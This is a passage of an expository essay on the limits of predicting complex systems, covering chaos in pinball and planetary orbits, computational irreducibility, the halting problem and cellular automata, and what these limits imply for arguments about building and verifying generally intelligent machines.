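# The limits of predicting complex systems, and what they mean for building and verifying intelligent machines

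## What it means to model and predict a system

Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have found several limits on how well anyone can predict what a system will do. Some systems follow short, fully known rules but become unpredictable after a while. Others, such as a living brain or a national economy, have no complete mathematical description. In recent decades these limits have entered the debate about artificial intelligence. Some authors conclude from them that nobody can build a machine with human-level general intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make that case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Other authors conclude that people might build such a machine but could never prove that it will behave as they require. Whether these conclusions hold depends largely on which limit an author has in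 mind and on what the author means by state, model, prediction and complexity, words that everyday speech uses loosely.

### State, rule, trajectory

Take a weight on a light rod one metre long, swinging in a plane without friction. Two numbers fix its condition at any moment: the angle between the rod and the vertical, and the speed at which that angle is changing. Together they are the pendulum's *state*. The angle alone would not do, since a rod that points straight down may be at rest or at the fastest point of its swing. The *rule* is Newton's law of motion, which here gives the acceleration of the angle θ:

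θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L the length of the rod. Applying the rule to one state gives the state an instant later. Repeating this gives a *trajectory*, the particular sequence of states that the pendulum passes through from one start.

Each possible state of the pendulum is a point on a graph with angle on one axis and speed on the other. This graph is the pendulum's *phase space*. An ordinary back-and-forth swing traces a closed loop, which friction turns into a spiral towards the point of rest. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, give a phase space one dimension for each distinct state variable. The pendulum needs two. A litre of air needs more than 10²³, because each molecule has three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. A *dynamical system* is a set of possible states together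 with a rule for how they change.

The equation above is a *mathematical model*. It consists of variables that stand for chosen features of the pendulum and a relation that governs them. It leaves out the air, the stretch of the rod and the colour of the weight. Every model requires such choices, including the choice of grain, which for Landgrebe and Smith can range from microphysical particles to whole galaxies. The two basic types of model are deterministic, in which each state has exactly one successor, and stochastic, in which a state can have several successors, each with a probability.

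For small swings, the pendulum's equation has a simple solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t), where θ₀ is the angle of release. It gives the angle an hour from now directly, without following the 1,800 or so swings in between. If the angle of release is wrong by a tenth of a degree, the predicted angle is never wrong by more than that. An error in the rod's length matters more. If the rod is one millimetre longer than the modeller thinks, the true period is about 0.05 per cent longer than the predicted one, and after a thousand swings (a little over half an hour) the weight is on the left when the forecast has it on the right. So even a pendulum has a *prediction horizon*, a time after which the error exceeds what the user can accept. This horizon is easy to extend, because measuring the rod ten times more precisely makes it ten times longer.

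### Describing, explaining, predicting

Landgrebe and Smith rank three uses of science from least to most useful: describing, explaining and predicting a process. In their example of a parrot looking for food, plain English is enough to describe what the bird does. Explaining its behavior takes more, and predicting it takes a causal model, which they hold must be mathematical.

Explanation and prediction do not always go together. A geologist can explain why a fault slipped and still be unable to predict the date of the next earthquake, while English harbours had tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport cites researchers who make a similar distinction between explanation, which comes from building models, and prediction, which trained neural networks provide.

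Predictability also depends on what is being forecast. Nobody can say when a given radioactive atom will decay, yet physicists predict the properties of matter made of such atoms very well. Thurner (2018), in *Virtual social science*, uses this comparison to argue against the view that free will makes human societies unpredictable. The comparison is limited, because people, unlike atoms, can change their plans in response to a forecast. But it shows that a system can be predictable in bulk even when its parts are not. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, similarly grant that mathematical models can capture consistently repeating patterns in living things, such as the cycle of sleeping and waking. The claim that the brain is unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which behaviour, how far ahead and how accurately.

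### Complicated and complex

*Complex Systems*, a survey of the field by Newman (2011), defines a complex system as one with many interacting parts, whose collective behaviour does not follow trivially from the behaviour of each part. Its examples include ecosystems, stock markets and human society. *The PoCSverse Manifesto*, a set of course slides from the University of Vermont, gives much the same definition: many interrelated parts, no central control and emergent behaviour. It classifies watches and airplanes as "complicated" instead. A mechanical watch has many parts, but a watchmaker can say what each of them does. Engineered systems can also become complex, according to the slides, which give power grids as an example.

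Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek tried to make this broad idea exact in their textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018). The Complexity Science Hub (2018), the institute in Vienna to which all three belong, summarises their definition as systems of many interacting agents that change their properties while, and because, they interact. A tax changes the economy, which changes incomes, which change spending, which changes the economy again. Thurner writes the idea as two coupled equations, here without their indices:

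dσ/dt ~ F(M, σ)

dM/dt ~ G(M, σ)

σ stands for the states of the elements, such as the wealth of each person. M stands for the strength of the interactions between them, with a separate network for each type of interaction, such as trade, friendship or enmity. The upper equation alone describes the familiar situation in physics, where the pattern of forces stays fixed and only the states change. The pendulum is an example. Thurner holds that such systems are typically not complex, however complicated they may be. The lower equation lets the interactions change too. For example, a trader who grows rich attracts more trading partners, who in turn affect how rich the trader becomes.

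In general nobody can solve the pair of equations with a formula, so researchers look for F and G as update rules that change the states, then the interactions, then the states again. The textbook calls complex systems *algorithmic* in this sense, but it rejects the view that they are incomprehensible by nature, in a passage that Rapaport quotes. Thurner's showcase is Pardus, an online game with about 480,000 registered players, whose database holds every action and interaction of every character. With such a record, researchers can watch states and interactions change together even where the equations have no solution. Pardus is a favourable case because no real city keeps a database of that kind, and even a complete record of the past does not by itself provide a forecast.

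### Landgrebe and Smith's narrower sense

Landgrebe and Smith rely on the same textbook but are much more pessimistic about what models can do. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, which they define as systems whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. Examples include the solar system, a toaster and a car radio. Logic systems can be any size. Landgrebe and Smith count the language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as one because a computer runs it as an algorithm. A logic system has a fixed phase space, and its surroundings have little effect on how it works.

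Complex systems, as Landgrebe and Smith define them, have seven features. The list below follows their essay on Sam Harris, with some examples from their 2021 paper and from the philosopher Jonathan Simon's 2023 *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, which lists the same seven.

- Changing elements: new kinds of element and new patterns of interaction appear while the system runs, as happens in a language whenever somebody coins a word.
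- Element-dependent interactions: what passes between two elements depends on what kinds of thing they are, as with the different roles of enzymes and energy-carrying molecules when a cell attaches a phosphate group to a protein.
- Overlaid forces: several forces act at once and may affect each other, as when a dinner guest wants the chocolate éclair and also wants to lose weight.
- Non-ergodicity: the average over one long history differs from the average over all possible histories, so that watching for longer need not reveal stable statistics; their example is a group of children in a playground, whose patterns of play can change at any time.
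- A steady energy supply, or "drivenness": the system keeps taking in energy and giving it off, and so never settles into equilibrium, like a plant in sunlight.
- Context dependence: the surroundings alter the elements and the way they interact, as when an animal changes its behaviour on moving to a new habitat.
- Chaos: small differences at the start lead to large differences later, so that forecasting a brain would take measurements of its neurons far finer than any instrument can make.

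Some of these features also appear in ordinary objects. Refrigerators and laptops, for example, are driven. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the energy such devices give off is irrelevant to their main function. By the same reasoning, they class a steam engine as a logic system if you consider only its main function, and as a complex system if you also consider the dissipation of energy in its boiler. Whether an object is complex in this sense therefore depends on how you describe it, and asking whether the brain is complex means asking about some particular behaviour of it.

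Rapaport notices that Landgrebe and Smith's book also characterises complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for predictions that technology could rely on, which makes them unpredictable almost by definition. On that reading, the claim that complex systems resist prediction would not be a discovery, and one would have to show that a given brain, conversation or street is a complex system. The seven features are better treated as evidence of unpredictability than as a definition of it. They also do not carry equal weight. When Landgrebe and Smith restate the definition in 2026, they do not include chaos in their list, and they base the formal core of their argument on non-ergodicity.

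### Four things "unpredictable" can mean

Sometimes the forecaster has the right rule but does not know the starting state well enough. For example, a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from its end moves chaotically when swung hard. Newton's laws still hold exactly, but small errors in the starting state grow exponentially, at a rate given by the system's Lyapunov exponent. Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision therefore adds the same fixed amount of time to how far ahead the forecaster can predict, rather than multiplying it by ten.

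A forecaster may also know both the rule and the starting state perfectly and still have no shortcut to the answer. The pendulum's formula gives its state at the end of the hour without calculating the states in between. Nobody has such a formula for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. In general, finding the pattern after a million steps requires running all million steps. This property is called *computational irreducibility*. Irreducibility requires more than the absence of a formula, because a computer can often approximate the solution of an equation in a few coarse steps even when no formula for the solution exists. It limits only the speed of prediction, so a simulation that runs faster than the real process still gives a forecast.

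A third meaning of "unpredictable" is that no general procedure exists for making the prediction. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Such problems are called *undecidable*. Landgrebe and Smith use this one, the halting problem, as an example of mathematical impossibility, which holds regardless of the data or hardware available. The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but the answer is easy to find for many individual programs.

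When a system's rule is unknown or changes over time, better instruments and faster computers do not help by themselves, because researchers do not yet have a rule to compute with. This is Landgrebe and Smith's main argument. They claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models, equations, parameters and initial conditions, which for one brain would cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment around them. In 2026 they explicitly deny claiming that the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable once known. An unknown rule and a changing rule are different problems, however. Researchers may later learn a rule they do not know today, and a rule that changes may do so in a lawful way. Thurner's lower equation, for example, is a rule for how the interactions change. Much of his disagreement with Landgrebe and Smith is about whether anyone can write such a rule for the systems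 that matter.

A real system can be unpredictable in more than one of these senses. In a stock market, nobody can measure the participants' intentions, and the participants also change their strategies. But evidence for one limit is not evidence for another. Turing's undecidability theorem, for example, has no bearing on how far ahead meteorologists can forecast rain.

### Two conclusions about machines

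Landgrebe and Smith argue that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine at least as capable as humans across the problems humans deal with, is impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They claim that the only way to engineer AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour. They hold that no such model is possible for a complex system, and they count the human neurocognitive system as complex. They do allow for partial success. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, they write that a machine can emulate a mind only in the way a weather forecast emulates the weather.

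The other conclusion is about *verification*, which means showing that a machine will meet its specification before anyone relies on it. A specification is a precise statement of what the machine must or must not do. Landgrebe and Smith also come close to this conclusion when they discuss self-driving cars. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they write that such cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, and that "where complex systems are involved this cannot be attained". Someone can accept this and still expect engineers to build generally intelligent machines, perhaps by training them on data without a full model of how they work. The impossibility argument depends mainly on rules that are missing or changing. Doubts about verification also rest on undecidability, because asking whether a program will ever do something forbidden closely resembles asking whether it will ever stop.

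## Small errors that grow: chaos in pinball and in three-body orbits

Better measurement extends the prediction horizon of a chaotic system far less than that of a simple pendulum. To see why, start two copies of a chaotic system a tiny distance δ₀ apart in phase space and follow both. On average the distance between them grows as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. If λ is positive, the system has *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. The inverse, 1/λ, is the *Lyapunov time*, in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The formula holds only while the error is small, since two states can't be further apart than the system is large. It also describes an average, and real errors grow in bursts.

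Suppose a forecaster can accept an error of Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Each tenfold gain in precision therefore extends the forecast horizon by ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times. Doubling the horizon requires squaring the ratio Δ/δ₀. If a precision of one part in a thousand is enough for a one-week forecast, a two-week forecast needs one part in a million and a four-week forecast needs one part in a trillion.

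### Three disks on a pinball table

School geometry is enough to work out how fast a small error grows in pinball. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses the game to argue that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent player. He reduces the table to three round disks of radius R, set in an equilateral triangle with a gap of L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed stays constant. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

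Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's centre, so that its line of travel passes the centre at a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. Now send a second ball along a parallel path, shifted sideways by a tiny distance db. It hits the disk at a slightly different place, and the angle there differs by

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so turning the surface by dθ turns the outgoing path by 2dθ. The two balls must then travel at least L to reach another disk. By that time the distance between them is at least

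2L dθ = (2L/R) · db / cos θ ≥ (2L/R) db

because cos θ is never more than one. This distance plays the part of db at the next disk, and after N bounces the error has grown by a factor of at least (2L/R)ᴺ.

Heninger takes R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, so an error grows by a factor of 5 with each bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 1.6 thousandths of a millimetre after six bounces and 2.4 cm after twelve. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the middle, the other misses it.

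If we count time in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, and the horizon formula gives the number of bounces a player can predict. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three. Placing it a thousand times more precisely adds ln 1000 / ln 5, or about four bounces, for a total of seven. Another thousandfold gain, down to the width of an atom, brings the total to nearly twelve. Even these figures are too high, because Heninger assumes that the ball's speed and direction are known perfectly and leaves out the small distance that already separates the two paths as they leave each disk.

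A ball sent exactly along the line between the centres of two disks would bounce back and forth forever. The rules of its motion are simple, but a ball that starts an atom's width to one side of that line will escape from between the disks within a dozen bounces.

Even a player with perfect instruments could not eliminate the initial error, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object's position and velocity can both be fixed. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the smallest possible error at the first disk is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Heninger puts it at about the width of an atom, which is too large for something as heavy as a pinball. If the error grows by a factor of five per bounce, it reaches the size of a disk after about 22 bounces, rather than the 12 that follow from Heninger's estimate. His argument still holds, because ten million times more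 precision adds only ten bounces. In practice, the random jostling of the atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the shot earlier.

Treating the ball as a quantum wave does not improve the forecast. Heninger explains that the centre of the wave packet follows the classical path while its width grows at the rate given by the classical Lyapunov exponent. After a dozen or so bounces, the wave covers much of the table, and a physicist can give only probabilities for where the ball will be. Quantum mechanics also sets a minimum for the initial uncertainty δ₀, so better instruments cannot extend the forecast past a certain point.

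### Poincaré, Sundman and the missing formula

Errors grow in the same way when bodies move under gravity, with no disks to bounce off. The *three-body problem* is to predict the motion of three point masses that attract one another by Newton's law, given their initial positions and velocities. Newton solved the two-body case completely. In the eighteenth century, Euler and Lagrange found exact solutions for three bodies, but only for special starting conditions, such as three bodies at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

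*The simplest complexity* (Kol, 2025) describes how the search for a general solution led to the discovery of chaos. In 1885 King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway announced a mathematical competition in which one problem was to find a series giving the positions of any number of gravitating bodies. Henri Poincaré won the prize without finding the series. His essay dealt with a simpler case, in which a body of negligible mass moves in the plane of two others that circle each other.

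Poincaré studied what happens to a body that starts slightly off a periodic orbit. Each period multiplies the deviation by certain factors, and he found that some of these factors were greater than one. A factor of two would multiply the deviation by about a billion in thirty periods. He also proved that the system has no conserved quantities beyond the one already known. Mathematicians had hoped to use additional ones to reduce the problem to one they could solve.

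The three-body problem has a solution, although people often conclude that it doesn't. In 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman published an infinite series that converges to the correct positions at all times, provided the system's total angular momentum is not zero. It converges too slowly for astronomers to use it to compute orbits. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, writes that Poincaré showed that it is impossible to find an analytical solution valid for all time. That fairly describes the series astronomers were using, which generally diverge, but Sundman's series is a counterexample for three bodies. Stone and Leigh (2019), in *A Statistical Solution to the Chaotic, Non-Hierarchical Three-Body Problem*, make the narrower claim that chaos rules out "tractable" formulae, and cite Sundman.

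A faster series would not extend the horizon anyway, since anyone who used it would still have to put in measured starting positions. Whether a system has a formula and whether it is chaotic are separate questions. The rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied over and over to a number between 0 and 1, has an exact formula for its nth value:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

Because of the 2ⁿ in the formula, any error in the starting angle doubles at every step. After forty steps, an error in the twelfth decimal place makes the forecast useless, even with a complete solution.

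### Running the solar system 2,501 times

The motion of the solar system can be predicted much further ahead than that of a pinball. In 1989 Laskar found that the motion of the inner planets is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. He averaged the equations over the planets' orbits, which left 153,824 terms describing how the orbits slowly change shape and let a computer advance the equations 500 years at a time. Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed the figure in 1992 by simulating 100 million years of the planets' motion without this averaging.

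Laskar's rule of thumb is that an error in the Earth's position grows tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today would grow to 150 metres in 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. If the initial error were a thousand times smaller, 15 millimetres, it would take 130 million years to grow that large.

Faster computers do not extend how far ahead we can predict planetary orbits. *Mean-element Parareal* (Hippke, 2026) computes 5 billion years of planetary motion in 52 minutes on 64 processor cores. But two runs that differ only in how the computer rounds its numbers still diverge within about 100 million years.

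Once small errors have grown too large for a reliable forecast, a single simulation shows only one possible future. In 1994 Laskar showed how widely these futures can differ by searching for one in which Mercury could collide with Venus. He ran his averaged equations for the planets' motion for 500 million years, then added four copies with a planet's position changed by 15 metres. He ran them all for another 500 million years and kept the one in which Mercury's orbit had become most elongated. After 13 rounds of this, covering less than 3.5 billion years, the orbit was elongated enough for a collision. The same method did not work for Venus, Earth or Mars.

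To estimate how likely Mercury is to collide with Venus, Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 versions of the solar system over 5 billion years, roughly until the Sun becomes a red giant. The versions started from slightly different states, all within the uncertainty of the observations, and the model included the Moon and general relativity. Each run took nearly four months, and Paris Observatory's *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009) puts the total at 7 million hours of processor time.

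In about 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became very elongated. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) reports 16 collisions: nine between Mercury and Venus, six between Mercury and the Sun, and one between Mars and the Sun. In one run the disturbance spread to Mars, and after about 3.3 billion years the whole inner solar system became unstable. Laskar and Gastineau examined 201 variants of that run. Mars left the solar system in five of them, and Mercury, Venus or Mars hit the Earth in 48.

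The 2021 study found 42 collisions in 10,560 solutions of the averaged equations, or 0.4 per cent, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier 1 per cent estimate. The choice of model matters much more. When Laskar left out general relativity, the probability of a collision rose to about 60 per cent. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added passing stars, which earlier work had mostly ignored, and found that they raise the odds of Mercury becoming unstable by 50 to 80 per cent. Running thousands of copies deals with uncertainty about the starting state, but it doesn't correct an error that every copy shares.

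The collisions with the Earth are less certain. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) reports that the Earth's orbit stayed stable in all 1,600 runs, and raises the question of whether the 2009 calculation handled Mercury's close encounters accurately enough. But if the true rate is one in 2,501, 1,600 runs would quite likely contain no such case, so the two results are compatible.

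### Data finer than the Planck length

Physicists usually take the *Planck length*, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, as the scale below which distance may lose its meaning, so the best conceivable measurement would be accurate to that length. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) gives figures for a chaotic system the size of the Milky Way. Its Lyapunov exponent is 0.1681 per unit of time, and the Planck length is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of its diameter. The horizon formula then gives about 760 units of time before an error of one Planck length grows as large as the system, compared with 82 for a measurement accurate to one part in a million. Some fifty extra decimal places therefore make the horizon about nine times longer.

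Whether the prediction horizon is long enough depends on how long the system lasts. Three stars of similar mass that pass close to one another usually eject one and leave the other two as a pair. If this happens before the horizon, an astronomer with good enough data could predict the triple's whole history. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, measured how good the data would have to be.

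Boekholt and his co-authors set up 1,212 triples of equal masses, each starting from rest in a different triangle. A program that calculates to about 300 decimal places followed each triple until one body had left for good, then reversed all the velocities and ran the motion back for the same length of time. Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time, so an exact calculation would return the bodies to where they started. The researchers accepted a run if every coordinate came back correct to about three decimal places. They began with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and, if a run failed, repeated it with a smaller tolerance, down to a limit of 10⁻⁷⁰.

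With tolerances close to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about 16 digits, half of the triples failed the test. At 10⁻⁷⁰ about 1 per cent still failed. The results fit a simple law, in which f is the fraction that fails and ε the tolerance:

log₁₀ f = 0.029 log₁₀ ε + 0.15

Ten more digits of precision therefore only halve the number of failures. The longest simulation took a month.

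Boekholt and colleagues apply this law to three black holes, each a million times as heavy as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) from the others. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths. Setting ε to 10⁻⁵¹ makes f just under 5 per cent, and they conclude that up to 5 per cent of such triples are fundamentally unpredictable.

This result comes from simulated triples that all started from rest and so had no angular momentum. The researchers expect triples with other starts to follow a somewhat different law. The result also treats the Planck length as an absolute limit, which is an unconfirmed assumption about physics. By the same calculation, at least 95 per cent of these triples are predictable to the end from data coarser than the Planck length, although many of them would need data far more precise than any real instrument can provide.

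### What remains predictable

Every chaotic system is predictable for a while. Laskar and his colleagues have published planetary orbits that are accurate over a few tens of millions of years. The atmosphere is chaotic too, but weather services issue useful forecasts for the coming days.

Many systems have regions of phase space where errors grow slowly or hardly at all. In Laskar's long simulations, the orbits of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune stay almost perfectly regular for billions of years, while Mercury's wanders. Andrey Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser proved between 1954 and 1963 that most trajectories of a regular system stay regular under a small disturbance. Laskar notes that their theorems do not apply directly to the solar system, because the planets are much too heavy.

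Three-body systems have regular regions as well. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports regular patches mixed in with chaotic ones even when neighbouring starting points in a three-body system's phase space lay only 1/320 of a Planck length apart. Within a regular patch, a tiny disturbance does not change the outcome. Whether a triple is predictable therefore depends on where in phase space it starts, and an astronomer may be unable to tell whether that point lies in a regular patch or a chaotic one.

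Statistics over many systems are often accurate even when forecasts for individual systems are not. When Boekholt and colleagues compared their least precise calculation with their most precise one, the same starting conditions often led to very different lifetimes. Over all 1,212 triples, however, a standard statistical test detected no difference between the two sets of lifetimes, or between the energies of the pairs left behind.

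Stone and Leigh turned this kind of regularity into a formula. They assume that chaotic motion wipes out every trace of a triple's starting state except what physics conserves, namely its total energy and angular momentum. Every final state that is compatible with those two quantities is then equally likely, and adding up the possibilities gives the probability of each kind of outcome. For triples with a lot of angular momentum, for instance, the eccentricity e of the surviving pair's orbit (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a very elongated ellipse) has the probability density

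(6/5) e (1 + e)

so that 80 per cent of pairs should have an eccentricity above one half.

Stone and Leigh tested the formula on three sets of about 100,000 simulated encounters between a pair and a single star. It failed for encounters that ended quickly, because their outcomes still depended too much on how they started. It worked well for the roughly half that became chaotic, especially those with at least two periods in which all three stars mingled and no two formed a pair. Even there the match was not exact. They suspect the cause is either leftover regions of regular motion or their simplified definition of when a triple has broken up.

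Kol objects to that definition because it relies on an adjustable radius that has no basis in the physics. His own theory has no such radius. It calculates how fast triples leave the chaotic region, much as one might calculate how fast gas leaks from a container. In a later comparison that Kol and Leigh both co-wrote, one set of simulations used stars of 10, 15 and 20 solar masses, and the lightest star escaped in 78.4 per cent of the chaotic cases. Kol's formula gives 78.4 per cent, and Stone and Leigh's gives 87.2. Across all the sets of masses, Kol's predictions were off by about 1 per cent and those of the older theories by 7 to 10. To predict the outcomes in full detail, his theory also requires the probability that an encounter turns chaotic, which researchers still have to measure by simulation.

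## Systems with no shortcut: irreducible and undecidable behaviour

Forecasts of pinball and planetary orbits fail because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. Some systems are unpredictable even when their starting state is known exactly. The clearest examples are *cellular automata*, rows or grids of cells that all change colour together, one step at a time, under a single fixed rule. John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam introduced them in the 1940s to simulate self-reproduction. In the simplest ones, each cell is either black or white, so anyone can write down a starting row without error, and a computer can run the rule without rounding.

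### A few rows of Rule 30

In the *elementary* automata, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s, the cells form a single row. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram writes 1 for black and 0 for white and reads the eight outcomes as a binary number, which gives each rule its name. Rule 30 is 00011110:

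| Pattern now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell next | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with one black cell in a white row. That cell has the pattern 010, and the white cells on either side of it have 001 and 100. All three patterns give black, so the next row has three black cells. The middle one now has the pattern 111 and turns white. Four steps give:

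```
step 0:      1
step 1:     111
step 2:    11001
step 3:   1101111
step 4:  110010001
```

The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and goes on as if at random. The obvious way to find its millionth entry is to run the rule a million times.

Other cells in the same picture are easy to predict. After the first step, every row begins with two black cells. From step 2, the third cell is always white, and the fourth alternates between white and black because the patterns 100 and 101 produce opposite colours. The fourth cell is white at every even step, including step one million.

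Some rules have a shortcut for the whole row. Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step, and white otherwise. If the pattern starts from a single black cell and n is a power of two, the row after n steps has exactly two black cells, each n places from the starting cell. Since 1,048,576 is a power of two, we can draw the row for that step without computing the rows before it.

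### Computational irreducibility

Simulating every step of a physical process always gives the outcome, as Wolfram points out in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). If no other method is substantially faster, the process is *computationally irreducible*.

Irreducibility is hard to define precisely. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call the definition loose because running times on different kinds of computer are hard to compare. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points to a different weakness. A definition that requires going through the system's exact steps would count the system as reducible if a slightly different route also reached step n, even if that route were just as long and therefore no shortcut.

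Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, call a process irreducible if every way of computing its nth state follows approximately the same path as the simulation. They prove that no computation of the nth state of such a process can be faster than the simulation. The theorem does not establish which processes meet the definition.

For most of the systems that interest Wolfram, irreducibility is still a conjecture. *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) sorts automata into four classes by their long-run behaviour: those that settle down, those that repeat or form nested patterns, those that look random, and those in which local structures move about and interact. From computer experiments, Wolfram proposed that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible, but random-looking behaviour, such as that of Rule 30, does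 not prove that an automaton has no shortcut.

Wolfram also thinks that irreducible processes are common in nature. In *A New Kind of Science*, he tentatively extends the idea to human thought, writing "I suspect". Some philosophers have looked for a link between irreducibility and free agency. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) explicitly declines to infer agency from computational difficulty. That seems right, since a row of black and white cells can be hard to predict even though it has no agency.

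### The halting problem

The firm results come from the *halting problem*, which Turing proved undecidable. *Undecidability in physics*, a review of the field by Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2025), sketches a short version of the proof.

Suppose a program H could solve the halting problem. Given any program and input, H always outputs *yes* if the program stops on that input and *no* if it runs forever. A programmer could then build H into another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs *yes*, D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs *no*, D stops.

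D can take its own text as input. If H then outputs *yes*, meaning that D stops, D loops forever. If H outputs *no*, meaning that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

The same argument works with a time limit. Suppose H could tell in half a million steps whether any program stops within a million. Let D be built from H as before, and let it run on its own text. If H outputs *no*, D stops after just over half a million steps, well within the limit. If H outputs *yes*, D never stops. H is wrong either way, so no general method can predict every program's behaviour in half the time the program takes to run.

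This is the part of irreducibility that has been proved. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) describes undecidability as the limiting case of irreducibility, in which some computations become infinitely long. It also says that an argument of this kind makes it straightforward to prove that any computation with the full power of a computer is irreducible. That can't be true of every run, since many programs are simple and predictable.

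Some cases of the halting problem are as hard as famous problems in mathematics. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, imagines a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. Nobody knew then whether it would stop, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof shows that it never will. Other cases are beyond the usual methods of proof. In 2016, Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia described a machine with 7,910 internal states. If the standard axioms of mathematics are sound, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove from those axioms that it does.

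### Rule 110 and the Game of Life

A system that can imitate every computer program is *universal*. Some questions about its future are undecidable, because an algorithm that could always answer them would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Universal systems can be simple. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and all other cells stay the same. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal, and Matthew Cook published a proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

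Rule 110 produces "particles", small patterns that move across a regular background and change when they collide. Cook arranged them so that their collisions carry out the steps of a *cyclic tag system*. Such a system repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the next word from a fixed list to the end. Cyclic tag systems can compute anything a computer can, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting row, whether a given particle will ever appear.

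Cook's proof requires an endlessly repeating pattern on each side of the row, and according to Esolang's *Rule 110*, a wiki page, nobody knows whether the rule is universal without these patterns. The running time of his construction also grew exponentially with that of the program it imitated, so a forecaster who recognised the program could have run it directly and finished far sooner. Universality therefore does not show that predicting Rule 110 requires computing every step. Elementary CA Zoo's *Rule 110 · Class IV · universality* credits Neary and Woods with reducing the slowdown from exponential to polynomial in 2006.

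Israeli and Goldenfeld found a small shortcut for Rule 110. Some patterns can appear only in its first few steps. A program that works with blocks of 21 cells can ignore these patterns after 21 steps, which cuts its table of rules to about 3 per cent of the full size. This reduces the computing resources needed but leaves the long-run questions undecidable.

Conway's Game of Life is universal too, even with a finite starting pattern. On its square grid, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. No algorithm can determine for every pattern whether it will eventually die out, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem.

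### One particle and a set of mirrors

Moore, then a physics graduate student at Cornell University, showed that a single moving particle can behave like a computer. The explanation starts with a simple chaotic rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, doubles it and drops the whole part. Under this rule, 0.01101 becomes 0.1101, then 0.101. Each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so predicting one more step takes one more digit of the starting number. But a forecaster who has all the digits can find the state after a thousand steps without computing the steps in between, because it begins with the thousand-and-first digit of the starting number.

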